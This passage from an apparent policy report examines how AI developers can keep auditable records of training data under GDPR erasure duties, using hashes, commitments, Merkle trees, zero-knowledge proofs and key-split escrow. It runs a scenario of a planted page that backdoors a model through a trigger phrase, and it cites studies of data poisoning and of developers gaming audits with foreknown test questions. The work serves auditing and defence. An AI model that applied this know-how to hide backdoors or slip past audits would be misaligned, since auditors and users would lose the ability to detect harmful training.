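The list could still help an auditor. If an attacker asks the developer to erase a planted page, the developer adds that page's fingerprint to the suppression list. If a copy of R turns up, a match would show that the developer once had R and erased it. If the entry also records the dataset version, the auditor could tell which models could have trained on R. But the GDPR restricts the use of personal data for new purposes. A developer that wants to use the list in security investigations should say so when it creates the list, and would have to justify that use separately.

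### How LAION removed images without looking at them

The removal of suspected child abuse images from LAION-5B shows what organisations can do with hashes alone. LAION, a nonprofit research group, had published the dataset as 5.8 billion links to captioned images. In December 2023 Thiel reported 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in it, and outside experts had validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. Thiel's team mainly matched image hashes against databases held by child protection organisations and did not view the abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

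LAION withdrew the dataset and began cleaning it. LAION (2024) explains that it already had hashes of the images, which it had computed in March 2023 with the older MD5 and SHA-1 algorithms because of research by Carlini and colleagues on poisoned image datasets. Specialist bodies supplied hashes of known abuse images, and LAION compared the two lists without opening any links.

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
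|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel at Stanford | 3,114 in the main list | 1,714 |

LAION removed 2,236 links, or 0.000038% of the dataset, including the 1,008 that Thiel's report had identified. The total is smaller than the sum of the matches, presumably because the lists overlapped.

The episode is a good argument for keeping level 3 records, since LAION made the hashes to detect poisoning and later used them for something it hadn't planned. But exact matching misses any image that somebody has resized or recompressed. LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound, but that figure covers only images its partners already knew about. Thiel also used classifiers and searches for similar images, which produced new candidates that outside experts verified.

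Publishing the cleaned dataset could have exposed the 2,236 suspected links to anyone who compared it with the old version. LAION hid them by also removing about 65 million other links that its filters flagged as risky, so only about one in 29,000 removed links was a suspected one.

A text developer could do something similar when it publishes an updated list of page addresses. If the imaginary developer erased 1,840 pages on request and dropped another million at random, it would lose 0.1% of its data. An outsider who noticed that P was missing would have little reason to think anyone had asked for its removal.

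LAION's cleanup also included a case closer to P. Human Rights Watch reported 399 links to pages that might contain private information about children. LAION could confirm this for only some of the links but removed every one that matched the report. It didn't need hashes for this because it had the addresses.

No equivalent body seems to collect hashes of planted web pages. One would be useful, because a company that found R could report its hash and let every other developer check for it. But developers could compare lists directly only if they all used plain hashes or the same key. Plain hashes are the easiest to reverse or match to public copies, and a key that dozens of companies share is unlikely to stay secret for long.

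### What hashes can show about Q and R

Hashes work well for Q because the auditor already has the test question and can look for its 13-word runs. The developer can keep plain hashes of 13-word runs for as long as it likes, which lets auditors do the test without the developer's help.

For R, the auditor has only the two-word trigger phrase, which is too short to match any of these runs. If the auditor never finds a copy of R, they can't learn its contents from the hash.

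A copy could come from a web archive, another developer's dataset, or the model itself if Microsoft's scanner got it to repeat part of R. If the developer had kept plain hashes of every overlapping run, the auditor would need only a 12-token fragment and could extend it token by token, as an attacker would, to recover the rest of R in less than a second.

That would be an excellent result for the audit. But the developer couldn't tell R from P when it erased them, so it would have had to keep the same kind of hashes for both. Anyone with the list of hashes and the first line of Jane Roe's post could recover the rest of the post too.

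## Cryptographic commitments and proofs of training

A developer that keeps its own list of hashes can edit it. If the imaginary developer learned that training on R had created a backdoor in its model, it could delete R's hash and tell the auditor that it had never collected the page. A cryptographic commitment makes this kind of lie detectable. Before training, the developer publishes a short value that commits it to the exact contents of the whole training set.

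### Binding and hiding

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) defines a commitment as a function of a message and a random value. The developer publishes the result. To open the commitment later, the developer reveals the message and the random value, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

A commitment is binding if the developer can't feasibly find a second message that fits the same published value. It is hiding if the published value reveals nothing about the message.

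The Pedersen commitment is a standard example:

C = gᵐ × hʳ

Here *m* is a number that stands for the document (in practice, its hash), *r* is the random value, and *g* and *h* are public numbers. The multiplication takes place in a finite group, where results wrap around like hours on a clock.

Suppose the developer multiplies modulo 23, with *g* = 2 and *h* = 8. Powers of 2 repeat after 11 steps, so *m* and *r* run from 0 to 10. Committing to *m* = 5 with *r* = 4 gives 2⁵ × 8⁴ = 131,072, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. But *m* = 2 with *r* = 5 also gives 18. Each of the 11 possible messages has exactly one random value that leads to 18, so someone who sees only the 18 learns nothing about the message, however powerful their computer, a property cryptographers call perfect hiding.

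The toy version isn't binding, because anyone can see that 8 is 2³ and use this to calculate a second opening. Real systems use groups so large that nobody can work out which power of *g* equals *h*. The developer mustn't choose *h* freely, since it could then know the power, but it can derive *h* from the hash of a public phrase.

Binding therefore depends on the limits of computers, but hiding doesn't. A developer with a powerful enough quantum computer could find the missing power and open its old commitments to any document it liked, so those commitments might one day stop being evidence. The developer still couldn't work out P's contents from a commitment, which is good for Jane Roe.

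### One value for a billion documents

A Merkle tree combines many commitments into one. Suppose the training set has only eight documents, and that P is the fifth and R the seventh. The developer commits to each document separately, which gives the leaves C1 to C8. It hashes C1 and C2 together to get H12, and does the same for the other pairs to get H34, H56 and H78. Then it hashes H12 and H34 to get A, and H56 and H78 to get B. Finally, it hashes A and B to get the root, which it publishes with the date.

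To prove that document 3 was in the set, the developer gives the auditor the document, its random value, and C4, H12 and B. The auditor calculates C3, then combines C3 with C4 to get H34, H34 with H12 to get A, and A with B to get the root. If the result matches the published root, the document was in the set. Changing a single character in the document would produce a different root.

Now the developer erases P. It destroys the text and the random value but keeps C5. The proofs for the other seven documents still work, because every value they need still exists:

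| Document to prove | Other values the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | C2, H34, B |
| 2 | C1, H34, B |
| 3 | C4, H12, B |
| 4 | C3, H12, B |
| 6 | C5, H78, A |
| 7 (R) | C8, H56, A |
| 8 | C7, H56, A |

If the developer deleted C5 too but kept H56, only document 6 would lose its proof.

Proofs grow very slowly with the number of documents. A billion is slightly less than 2³⁰, so a proof for one of the imaginary developer's documents needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes. The leaves take up 32 gigabytes, and the random values take up about as much again because each has to be independent. If the developer saved space by calculating them all from one master key, it couldn't destroy P's value without destroying everyone else's.

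Hiding is useful even before anyone asks for erasure. The proof for document 6 includes C5, so if the leaves were plain hashes, an auditor who checked document 6 could also use C5 to test whether a text is a copy of P.

### What is left when the random value is gone

As long as the developer keeps the random value for document P, commitment C5 identifies P. Once the developer destroys that value, C5 is equally consistent with every possible document. Someone with a copy of P then can't check whether it matches the leaf, and nobody can ever prove which document the leaf recorded.

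The EDPB reaches the same conclusion in its blockchain guidelines. If the commitment is perfectly hiding and the organisation deletes both the original data and the random value, the board considers what remains "useless", since nobody can recover or even recognise the personal data. The board is more cautious about encryption and keyed hashes, which protect people only until somebody breaks the algorithm. It also expects the organisation to erase any other data that could identify the person indirectly, such as P's address.

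A developer can do all of this without a blockchain. It can print the root in a newspaper or send it to a regulator. The board recommends other tools unless an organisation needs a blockchain's strong protection against changes.

An audit loses a lot when a leaf can't be used to identify its document. Suppose the developer erased R by emptying its leaf, and another company finds a copy a year later. The auditor could have confirmed the match with a hash, but can't with the empty leaf. The auditor learns only that the seventh document existed and that the developer no longer has it. If the leaves are in training order, the auditor also learns when the model was trained on it.

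Before destroying its own copy of the random value, the developer could give it to the person who requested the erasure, as a receipt. Someone who had saved the page could then use the receipt to prove that the page was in the training set. This might help if the requester were an innocent person named in R, but an attacker would throw the receipt away. The legal position would also be less clear, because the EDPB's conclusion assumes that the random value no longer exists.

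A developer can also use an empty leaf to hide an embarrassing document, by destroying the document's random value and blaming an erasure request. The auditor can check the number of empty leaves against the version log, which lists 1,840 erasures before version 2.0, but can't tell whether each request was genuine. The commitment does rule out additions and substitutions, because each of the other 999,998,160 documents has to match its leaf.

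### Checking that the model trained on the committed data

A root fixes what the developer had before training, but the developer might have trained on something else. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* points out that an auditor can't normally be sure that a set of weights came from a given set of inputs, because training runs generally aren't reproducible.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose checks that are much cheaper than repeating the whole run. The developer gives the auditor the training data in order, the code, and the checkpoints saved during training. The auditor then carries out three checks:

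1. *Recalculate the random seed.* The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data, and the developer has to derive it from the hashes of all the documents. Changing one document would scramble the whole order, so the developer can't finish training and then invent a cleaner dataset that fits the same checkpoints.
2. *Test the model's memory.* A model tends to predict a text unusually well just after training on it. The auditor takes 1% of the documents from each stretch of training and checks whether this improvement appears at the right checkpoint. If the developer skipped many of the documents it declared, too few of them will show it.
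3. *Retrain suspicious stretches.* The auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Small differences are acceptable, since hardware adds some noise.

The first two checks require about 1.3% as much computation as training. Choi and colleagues simulated cheating on a model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and found the same memory effect in models with up to a billion parameters. The memory test could distinguish honest training from a run that skipped 5% of one stretch.

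Undeclared data is harder to detect, because the auditor doesn't know what to test the model's memory for. Retraining did reveal extra data when Choi and colleagues added 5% computer code to one stretch of web text. The added code came to about 25 million tokens, almost 60 times as many as the 250 poisoned documents in Anthropic's experiment contained. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet find inserted backdoors and describe it as a set of practical tests without a mathematical guarantee.

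These checks should still work fairly well after ordinary erasure requests. Retraining a segment of the run without P would change the result very slightly, probably by less than the auditor already allows for hardware noise. But because of the same allowance, the auditor can miss a few undeclared documents. To recalculate the seed after erasing P, a developer could derive it from the leaf commitments instead of plain hashes, although this would change the published method.

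### Proofs that keep the data secret

Choi and colleagues' method requires the auditor to see the data and the weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system called ZKAudit. The developer commits to every training example and takes the training order from a public source of random numbers. For each training step, it produces a proof that it calculated the new weights correctly from the old weights and the committed data. It then commits to the final weights. An auditor can send a question as a program, and the developer runs it on the committed data and weights and returns the answer with another proof.

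For instance, the program could count the documents that contain a certain two-word phrase. The auditor would get a count that the developer couldn't have faked, and wouldn't have to read any of the documents.

The main obstacle is the computation needed to produce the proofs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZKAudit on MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, and on a simple recommender system. Proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, while checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. A search for copyrighted images among 1,020 flower photographs cost $108. At 47.5 seconds per example, proving training on a billion examples would take one machine about 1,500 years, and a step of language model training needs far more computation than a step for MobileNet.

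Proofs about the data alone would take less computation, since they don't have to cover the training. Before erasing whatever the law requires, the developer could prove how many documents contained questions from a particular test. The proof would remain valid against the old root, so an auditor could trust the count years later. This works only for checks that somebody thinks of before the deletion, which rules out a search for R's trigger phrase.

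The thesis *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* describes a related design that also involves data owners. For example, a bank publishes a commitment to its records before training starts, and the developer commits to its training set. The auditor can then verify the training and learn how much the two sets overlap without seeing either. The thesis applies this to linear and logistic regression, which are much simpler than language models.

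### Proving that the developer removed something

The person named in P might want proof that the developer deleted the post. Inspecting the model isn't enough, because two training sets can produce the same weights even if only one contains P. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes that the developer prove it followed an agreed procedure.

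In one scheme, the developer keeps one list of hashes for its current training records and another for deleted records. After each update, the developer proves that it trained or unlearned correctly and that the two lists share no entries. A person who asked for deletion gets a short proof that their record is on the second list, and therefore not on the first.

In the main test, Eisenhofer and colleagues trained a linear regression on 100 records and deleted ten. Proving the training took 4 minutes 32 seconds. Proving the deletion took 4 minutes 58 seconds if the developer retrained the model, and 53 seconds with a faster approximate method. For a neural network with four hidden neurons, the training proof alone took over 24 minutes. The largest dataset had 554 records.

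The second list also carries the same privacy risks as any other suppression list. The system treats a copy of P from another site as a different record, so the developer could add that copy without breaking any rule. If the agreed procedure is an approximate form of unlearning, the proof shows that the developer carried it out, but not that it removed any of the deleted data's influence on the model.

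The table compares what the three systems establish.

| System | What a successful check shows | Largest published test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | The model very probably trained on most of the declared data | 124 million parameters for the full checks, 1 billion for the memory effect | About 1.3% of training computation, plus any retraining |
| ZKAudit | The weights came from the committed data by the stated steps | A small image classifier | 47.5 to 328 seconds per image |
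| Eisenhofer and colleagues | The developer ran the agreed procedure, and the record isn't in the current set | 554 records, or four hidden neurons | Up to 24 minutes per proof |

### Why nobody can prove that no copy remains

All these proofs cover only the dataset and model that the developer presents. Weng, Yao and colleagues point out in *Proof of Unlearning* (2022) that a dishonest company could delete someone's data from one copy of a model and keep serving customers with another. In their solution, a protected area of the processor signs a statement of exactly which code it ran and on what data. Customers can then check that their answers come from the model that went through the deletion.

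This ties the deletion to the model in use, but the developer could still have the data on another disk. Ordinary data can be copied perfectly without leaving a trace on the original, so no calculation on the developer's computers can show that a copy doesn't exist. Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, say that any formal account of deletion has to assume the organisation is honest, unless the organisation stores the data in a quantum memory. Quantum memory is an exception because an unknown quantum state can't be copied.

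The same limit applies to commitments. C5 stops identifying P only if the developer destroys the random value, and the developer can't prove that it has. Inspections and penalties for lying are therefore needed to enforce the destruction, which mathematics can't guarantee.

### Defining deletion

Cryptographers have also tried to define what an honest organisation must achieve when deleting data. Godin and Lamontagne describe a definition that Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan proposed in 2020. It compares a world where a person gives an organisation data and later has it deleted with a world where the person never contacts the organisation. The organisation is "deletion-compliant" if nobody can use its final records and everything that outsiders saw to tell the two worlds apart.

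This requirement is so strict that, as Godin and Lamontagne note, leaking a single bit violates it, so no service where users share content can meet it. A Merkle tree with an empty leaf also fails, because a developer that had never collected P would have one leaf fewer.

Godin and Lamontagne propose a weaker version that permits sharing. After the deletion, any information about the person left in the organisation's records must be something that could be reconstructed from what outsiders saw. They show that an organisation meets this standard if all its data structures are history-independent, meaning their stored form depends only on their current contents and not on the steps that produced them.

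Auditors, however, find an empty leaf or an entry in a version log useful because it shows that something used to be there. Failing to meet the definitions doesn't make either record illegal, since the definitions describe one sufficient way to respect the spirit of the law, not the minimum that the law requires. Both definitions also cover only data that people handed over themselves, so neither fits a post that a developer scraped from a forum well.

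### When a deletion reveals what it removed

Even perfect deletion can expose someone's data to an outsider who sees the system both before and after. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (Gao, Garg and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a model that reveals the sum of its training data. If the sum is 500 before a deletion and 458 afterwards, the deleted value was 42, although neither sum alone would have revealed it.

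They found the same effect in real models. An attacker who could query both versions of a simple language model, one that predicts each word from the previous one or two, recovered the entire deleted sentence. The experiments assumed that the developer had retrained from scratch without the sentence, so better unlearning wouldn't have helped. Differential privacy would prevent these attacks by adding enough random noise that no single record makes much difference. But it usually makes the model less accurate or requires more data.

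Publishing a new root after each deletion doesn't reveal what was deleted, because the leaves hide their contents. Answering auditors' questions is riskier. If the developer proves that one document in version 1.0 contains Jane Roe's username and that none in version 2.0 does, it has revealed what it erased. Deleting 1,840 documents at once doesn't hide this when the question is so specific, so these answers need the same safeguards as counts from a hash-matching service.

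This also makes it risky to give outsiders both the old model and its replacement, though an auditor would want both to check whether deleting some pages removed a backdoor.

### Objections to relying on commitments

A cryptographic commitment to a dataset can be valid even if the dataset is poisoned. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list this as a limitation of ZKAudit, which can prove that a developer trained correctly on the committed dataset but can't show whether that data is harmful.

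Luck and colleagues show that a dishonest developer can exploit this. In their scenario, the developer sees the auditor's test questions in advance and designs its training data around them. It then trains honestly, so every proof is valid. One of their models passed an audit that required 99% accuracy but got less than 30% on new questions of the same kind. Common statistical comparisons between the training data and the test data didn't reveal the manipulation. Six of the nine published audit systems they examined were at least partly vulnerable. Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in these systems isn't broken, but the systems prove something narrower than what an auditor wants to know.

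Their remedy is to have the developer commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test questions. With 10,000 questions, the auditor has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a model whose true error rate is more than four percentage points above the agreed limit.

That is a good answer for accuracy, but not for backdoors, which ordinary test questions rarely trigger. A commitment offers more modest help against backdoors. If someone later discovers the trigger and the text still exists, the auditor can search the documents the developer committed to, and the developer can't swap in a cleaner set.

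The other common objection is that a developer may commit to one dataset and train on another. The checks by Choi and colleagues make a large substitution risky for the developer. ZKAudit would rule out even a small one, but only for models far smaller than today's language models. None of these methods can show that a large model didn't also train on a few hundred undeclared documents.

How much this matters depends on whom the auditor distrusts. A developer that plants its own backdoor would leave the poisoned pages out of the commitment, and the auditor would probably never notice. But an outsider planted R, and the developer, not knowing it was harmful, would have no reason to leave it out. The developer should therefore publish the root before training, when nobody yet knows which documents will be embarrassing.

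## Escrow and third-party custody

A commitment lets an auditor check that a document belonged to the original training set, but someone still has to produce the document. The developer is an awkward choice because it may prefer to lose embarrassing documents, and because the longer it keeps the full dataset, the harder that is to justify under privacy law. An outside party could hold the records instead.

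An escrow agent keeps a deposit sealed until a stated event occurs, such as a court order. A third-party custodian can search the records and answers auditors' questions for as long as the arrangement lasts.

### Sealing a billion documents

To set up an escrow, the imaginary developer encrypts each document with a different random key, then gives the encrypted text to an escrow agent. A billion 32-byte keys take up 32 gigabytes, less than 1% of the space taken up by the 4 terabytes of text. Separate keys make it possible to decrypt 3,000 documents without decrypting the rest, or to make one document unreadable without affecting the others.

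An organisation that held all the keys could read everything at any time. The developer therefore splits each key among several holders, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to recover it. The standard method, Shamir's secret sharing, uses the fact that it takes two points to determine a line.

Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The developer picks a random slope, say 4, and calculates 7 + 4*x* for *x* = 1, 2 and 3, wrapping around at 11. The holders get 0, 4 and 8. The holders of 0 and 4 can see that the line rises by 4 at each step. One step back from 0 is −4, which wraps around to 7, the key. The holder of 0 alone learns nothing about the key, because each of the 11 possible keys has exactly one slope that produces a share of 0. To require three holders, the developer uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

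*TRUST* (2026) proposes a similar design for auditing the reasoning of AI systems. The design encrypts each step of a reasoning record with a separate key and gives auditors only the keys for the step they are checking and the steps directly before it. It also splits keys among several holders so that a minority of them can't recover the keys.

When a key is split among several holders, making documents easier to open also makes them harder to erase. If any *k* of *n* holders can recover the key, *n* − *k* + 1 of them have to delete their shares before it is unrecoverable. With five holders and a threshold of three, it takes three holders either to open a document or to destroy it. Lowering the threshold to two makes it easier to start an investigation, but then four holders have to delete their shares. A threshold of three out of five seems reasonable, and the holders might be the developer,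 a privacy regulator, a safety institute, a university and a civil society group.

The escrow agreement also has to define what triggers a release. An order from a court or regulator would be a clear trigger, and so would a backdoor that an independent laboratory has reproduced. "A safety concern" would be too vague, because someone could claim one at any time. Each release should cover only the documents that the investigation needs. The agreement needs an expiry date, perhaps a year after the developer withdraws the model, when the holders delete all their remaining shares.

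### Checking a sealed deposit

A developer could deposit a billion encrypted blank pages, and nobody would notice until the first release. To catch this sooner, the holders can open a random sample soon after the deposit and have a program compare it with the root that the developer published before training. A sample of 10,000 documents would almost certainly expose a deposit in which one document in a thousand was fake, but it would almost certainly miss 250 fake or planted pages among a billion.

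*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tests a related procedure for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. The provider commits to a record of every training step and seals the whole history before the auditor picks steps at random and repeats their computation. If the auditor checks ten of 200 steps, the chance of picking at least one false step is 5% when there is one and 41% when there are ten.

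Xia and colleagues also tried focusing the checks on steps with unusual statistics. In two tests with altered learning rates, this took 49% and 67% less time than purely random checks to reach a 90% chance of picking a false step. It took 38% more time when the provider had skipped some updates, because the skipped steps looked ordinary. The method does not cover harmful training data that the provider has honestly committed to, or collusion between provider and auditor.

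### Why sealing isn't erasing

Suppose Jane Roe asks the developer to erase P after the deposit. The developer might reply that it no longer has a readable copy and that no single organisation can open the sealed one.

Encrypted data in escrow is still personal data even if the means of decrypting it are split among several holders, because the escrow agreement exists so that they can combine their shares. An erasure request therefore applies to it. The EDPB points out in its draft anonymisation guidelines that encryption is reversible by nature. It also says that a person can be identifiable even if several organisations each have only part of what is needed to identify them, provided the organisations are reasonably likely to be able to combine the parts.

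The deposit is useful to auditors only if there is a significant chance that the holders will open P. If they will almost certainly never open it, as the developer could argue, the developer has no reason to keep the deposit.

Escrow is more useful for data that the developer may lawfully keep. If nobody has asked the developer to erase a page, sealing it makes keeping it for audits less intrusive and easier to defend. Escrow also suits the period of up to three months when a developer is deciding on an erasure request, because the developer may store the page during that time but may not use it for most purposes.

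To erase P, the developer sends its document number to all five holders, and at least three delete their shares, including any backups. The numbers should be random so that the holders don't learn which page they are erasing. Every copy of the encrypted text then becomes unreadable, even on old backup tapes that are hard to edit. The escrow agent should still delete the encrypted text where it can, since somebody might break the encryption one day. The developer also has to delete the entry in its index that links the number to P.

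### Whose ability to identify people counts

A custodian might argue that records aren't personal data in its hands if it can't tell whom they are about. The leading case is *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), decided by the CJEU, the EU's highest court. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency for failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for comments on compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each labeled with a random code that only the agency could match to a name. Several people complained that the agency hadn't told them it would share data with Deloitte.

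The CJEU ruled that coded data isn't always personal data for everyone, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The comments could be personal data for the agency but not for Deloitte, provided Deloitte could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters in other ways, such as by comparing the comments with other information. The agency still had to tell the commenters about Deloitte, because that duty depends on whether the agency could identify them when it collected the comments. A developer should likewise name its custodian in its privacy notice, whether or not the custodian can identify anyone from the data.

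The EDPB's draft guidelines apply the ruling differently depending on the holder's role. A holder that acts on the developer's behalf is a processor, and the EDPB judges whether the data is personal from the developer's perspective. In its example, a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The records are personal data for the agency too, because the retailer can identify the customers.

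An independent holder decides why and how it uses the data, so the EDPB considers the holder's own means of identifying people. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that sends excerpts from patient records to a research institute, which takes no instructions from the hospital and never returns the data.

At an event in December 2025, some businesses and lawyers wanted each processor to be judged by its own means of identifying people, according to the EDPB's *Report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*. Others replied that a processor acts for the controller and should share its perspective, and the draft adopts this view. Participants also asked for clarification on the role of data trustees and trusted third parties, which would include custodians of training data.

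*Context Is Not a Loophole*, a commentary on the draft, argues that the processor rule prevents companies from laundering personal data through a vendor that can't see the names. It suggests watching for fake independence, hidden keys and data that flows back to the sender. A custodian that the developer pays, instructs and can dismiss would probably not count as independent.

A contract that forbids the custodian from identifying anyone isn't enough either, because the EDPB doesn't count contractual bans as legal prohibitions. Such a clause can only supplement technical measures, and it should be reliable, verifiable and enforceable.

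### Can a custodian of P ever benefit?

The ruling does not help an independent custodian that holds P's readable text, because the post names Jane Roe. Removing her name would make little difference as long as a web search for one of her sentences still finds the original.

Courts have also been cautious about coded data. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) describes a French case about a company with roughly 78 million customer codes from pharmacies and 4 million patient codes from doctors. The databases contained no names, but they included details such as age, sex, medication and dates. France's highest administrative court agreed with the CNIL that the data was personal even though nobody had identified a patient, because someone with ordinary spreadsheet software could reconstruct a patient's treatment history.

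A custodian might hold only keyed hashes while a separate organisation keeps the key. The custodian alone can't link a hash to a person, but it also can't tell an auditor whether a page was in the training set. To do that, it needs the key holder to hash the page, and together the two can then identify a person's entry. If they do this routinely, it is hard to argue that identification is unlikely, so the hashes are probably personal data for the custodian once the arrangement works as intended.

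The ruling may help with records that auditors don't need to match to a document. For example, the custodian could hold the log of a filter for dangerous knowledge, with each document listed only by a random number. The log shouldn't include exact addresses or crawl times, since a rare combination of details could identify the page.

| Holder | Records | Personal data for the holder? |
|---|---|---|
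| A company that acts for the developer | Records about people the developer can identify, even if coded | Yes |
| An independent custodian | Readable text such as P | Yes |
| An independent custodian | Keyed hashes that it can test with a key holder's help | Probably |
| An independent custodian | Filter scores with random numbers | Possibly not |

An independent custodian that holds personal data needs its own legal basis for doing so and has to deal with erasure requests, including those the developer passes on. Transferring records to a custodian therefore doesn't avoid deletion duties, though a public body with a legal mandate might have better grounds than a company for refusing a request.

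### What existing arrangements show

Software companies have long deposited source code with escrow agents so that customers can maintain a product if its maker goes bankrupt. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* describes a commercial version that covers model weights and training data. The agent releases the deposit if the vendor fails, stops supporting the system or changes its terms in a way that disrupts the customer's operations. A backdoor wouldn't trigger a release. Software escrow deposits can also turn out to be incomplete or out of date when the customer needs them, so agents offer to test them in advance.

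Statistical offices and health services have more experience with custody. The UK's Office for National Statistics lets accredited researchers analyse detailed records for approved projects in a secure environment, and its staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for health research, gives researchers less direct access to the data. They write code using dummy data, and the platform runs it on the real records and publishes a log of what it ran.

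Comparing two totals can reveal one person's data, for example when one total was taken before that person's record was deleted and the other after, so checking each result separately isn't always enough. The US Census Bureau found a much larger version of this problem when its researchers reconstructed individual records from tables it had published after the 2010 census.

Child protection organisations show what a custodian can do with a clear legal mandate. US law lets the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children share hashes of reported abuse images with online services so the services can find copies. Outsiders can't easily check the hashes for mistakes because they aren't allowed to look at the images. No comparable law seems to exist for planted web pages.

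Copyright lawsuits offer the closest precedent for outsiders searching a language model's training data. In a case that authors brought against OpenAI, the parties agreed to inspection on a computer without internet access in a secured room. *The New York Times* and other publishers searched the data on virtual machines that OpenAI supplied. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their search data from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the original folder structure and file names, which made it far less useful. The company attributed the loss to a configuration change that the publishers had requested. Whoever was at fault, the incident is a good reason to have someone other than the developer run the machines.

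### Proposals for training data

Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive of public source code, may be the nearest thing to a working custodian of training data. Its CodeCommons project aims to trace the code that developers use to train models, using identifiers computed from each file's content. Di Cosmo (2025) gives the project's budget as 5 million euros of French funding over 30 months.

The Stack v2, a large dataset for training code models, came from this archive. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* explains that each file kept identifiers that lead to its version history. If a developer deletes its copy of a suspicious file, an auditor who has the file's identifier can look for it in the archive.

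Software Heritage asks developers who train on its code to identify that code precisely, for example by publishing the identifiers. It also says authors must be able to exclude their archived code from training. An excluded file can stay in the archive, which could suit auditors. However, the archive holds the original code, not developers' records of how they filtered and used it. Version histories also name authors, so the identifiers can lead to personal data.

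Other proposals are less developed. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025) suggests that governments could require AI companies to let qualified auditors trace a model's outputs to its training data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would have developers store training data themselves so that other countries could check compliance with a treaty. To protect privacy, it suggests encryption, storage periods of perhaps a few days, or keeping only a random sample that the inspecting side picks from a list of hashes. Storing data for a few days would be far too short to catch R, and a random sample would probably miss it.

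There seems to be no published pilot in which an outside body holds the training records of a general-purpose language model for safety auditors.

### Asking questions without seeing the data

Auditors don't necessarily need to read the records they search. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two trials with software from the nonprofit OpenMined. In the first, the video platform Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers mock data for writing their code. Dailymotion reviewed the code and let it run on the real data. Without seeing the real data, the researchers found that the platform didn't disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

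The other trial involved Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. It used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden from the machine's operator. The trial was a rehearsal in which Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model, and the institute supplied a public set of biology questions. The enclave kept each party's material hidden from the other and produced certificates showing that it had run only code both had approved. The evaluation took less than two hours.

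*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system that runs on similar hardware and publishes a proof tying each result to hashes of the audit code, the data and the model. A custodian could combine this proof with the developer's root to show that it had searched the committed training set rather than a cleaner one. The custodian would have to disclose how many documents were missing because they had been erased.

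Auditors may also need to hide their questions from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people have paid too little attention to the privacy of outside evaluators. In an investigation of R, a developer that learned the trigger phrase early could delete matching pages before the search. With an enclave, the developer could approve a general search program without seeing the phrase. But the same program could search for "Jane Roe" without the developer knowing, so the custodian would have to inspect each phrase.

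The amount of information that leaves also needs a limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests answering only yes or no where possible, and warns that even a few kilobytes could leak training data. For R, the custodian could release information in stages:

1. A yes or no shows whether any document contains the phrase, which takes one bit.
2. A count of the matching documents takes at most 30 bits.
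3. The numbers of 250 matching documents take 7,500 bits, or just under a kilobyte.
4. The text of those documents takes about a megabyte.

The auditor would need a stronger reason for each stage. If the count were 40 million, the phrase would probably be too common to be the trigger, and the auditor could stop searching.

Secure hardware still has vulnerabilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an Intel report of 55 discovered during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of the technology. As an alternative, the paper proposes a separate computer cluster that both sides guard. The inspecting side supplies the machines and makes sure they work as promised, while the developer controls everything that leaves the room. That would be cumbersome, but a search for one phrase needs only a small cluster. Privacy law still applies to the records under either approach, as most participants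 at the EDPB's event agreed.

### Objections and replies

Giving records to a custodian adds another place they can leak from. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute with excellent security still assumes that its data might leak over a long period. Key splitting helps, because a thief who steals the encrypted text also needs key shares from three organisations. It gives less protection in custody, because the custodian has to decrypt the records whenever it searches them.

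Coding the records doesn't remove the duty to protect them. Stalla-Bourdillon describes a British case in which hackers obtained details from 5.6 million payment cards, mostly without names. In February 2026, the Court of Appeal rejected the retailer's argument that it had no duty to protect card details from thieves who couldn't identify the owners.

Cost is a weaker objection, at least for text. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a 2024 price of $90 for a 2-terabyte drive, and two drives would hold the imaginary developer's documents. Most of the money would go on staff who vet questions, handle erasure requests and guard the machines. Several developers could share a custodian, though it would have to keep their records separate.

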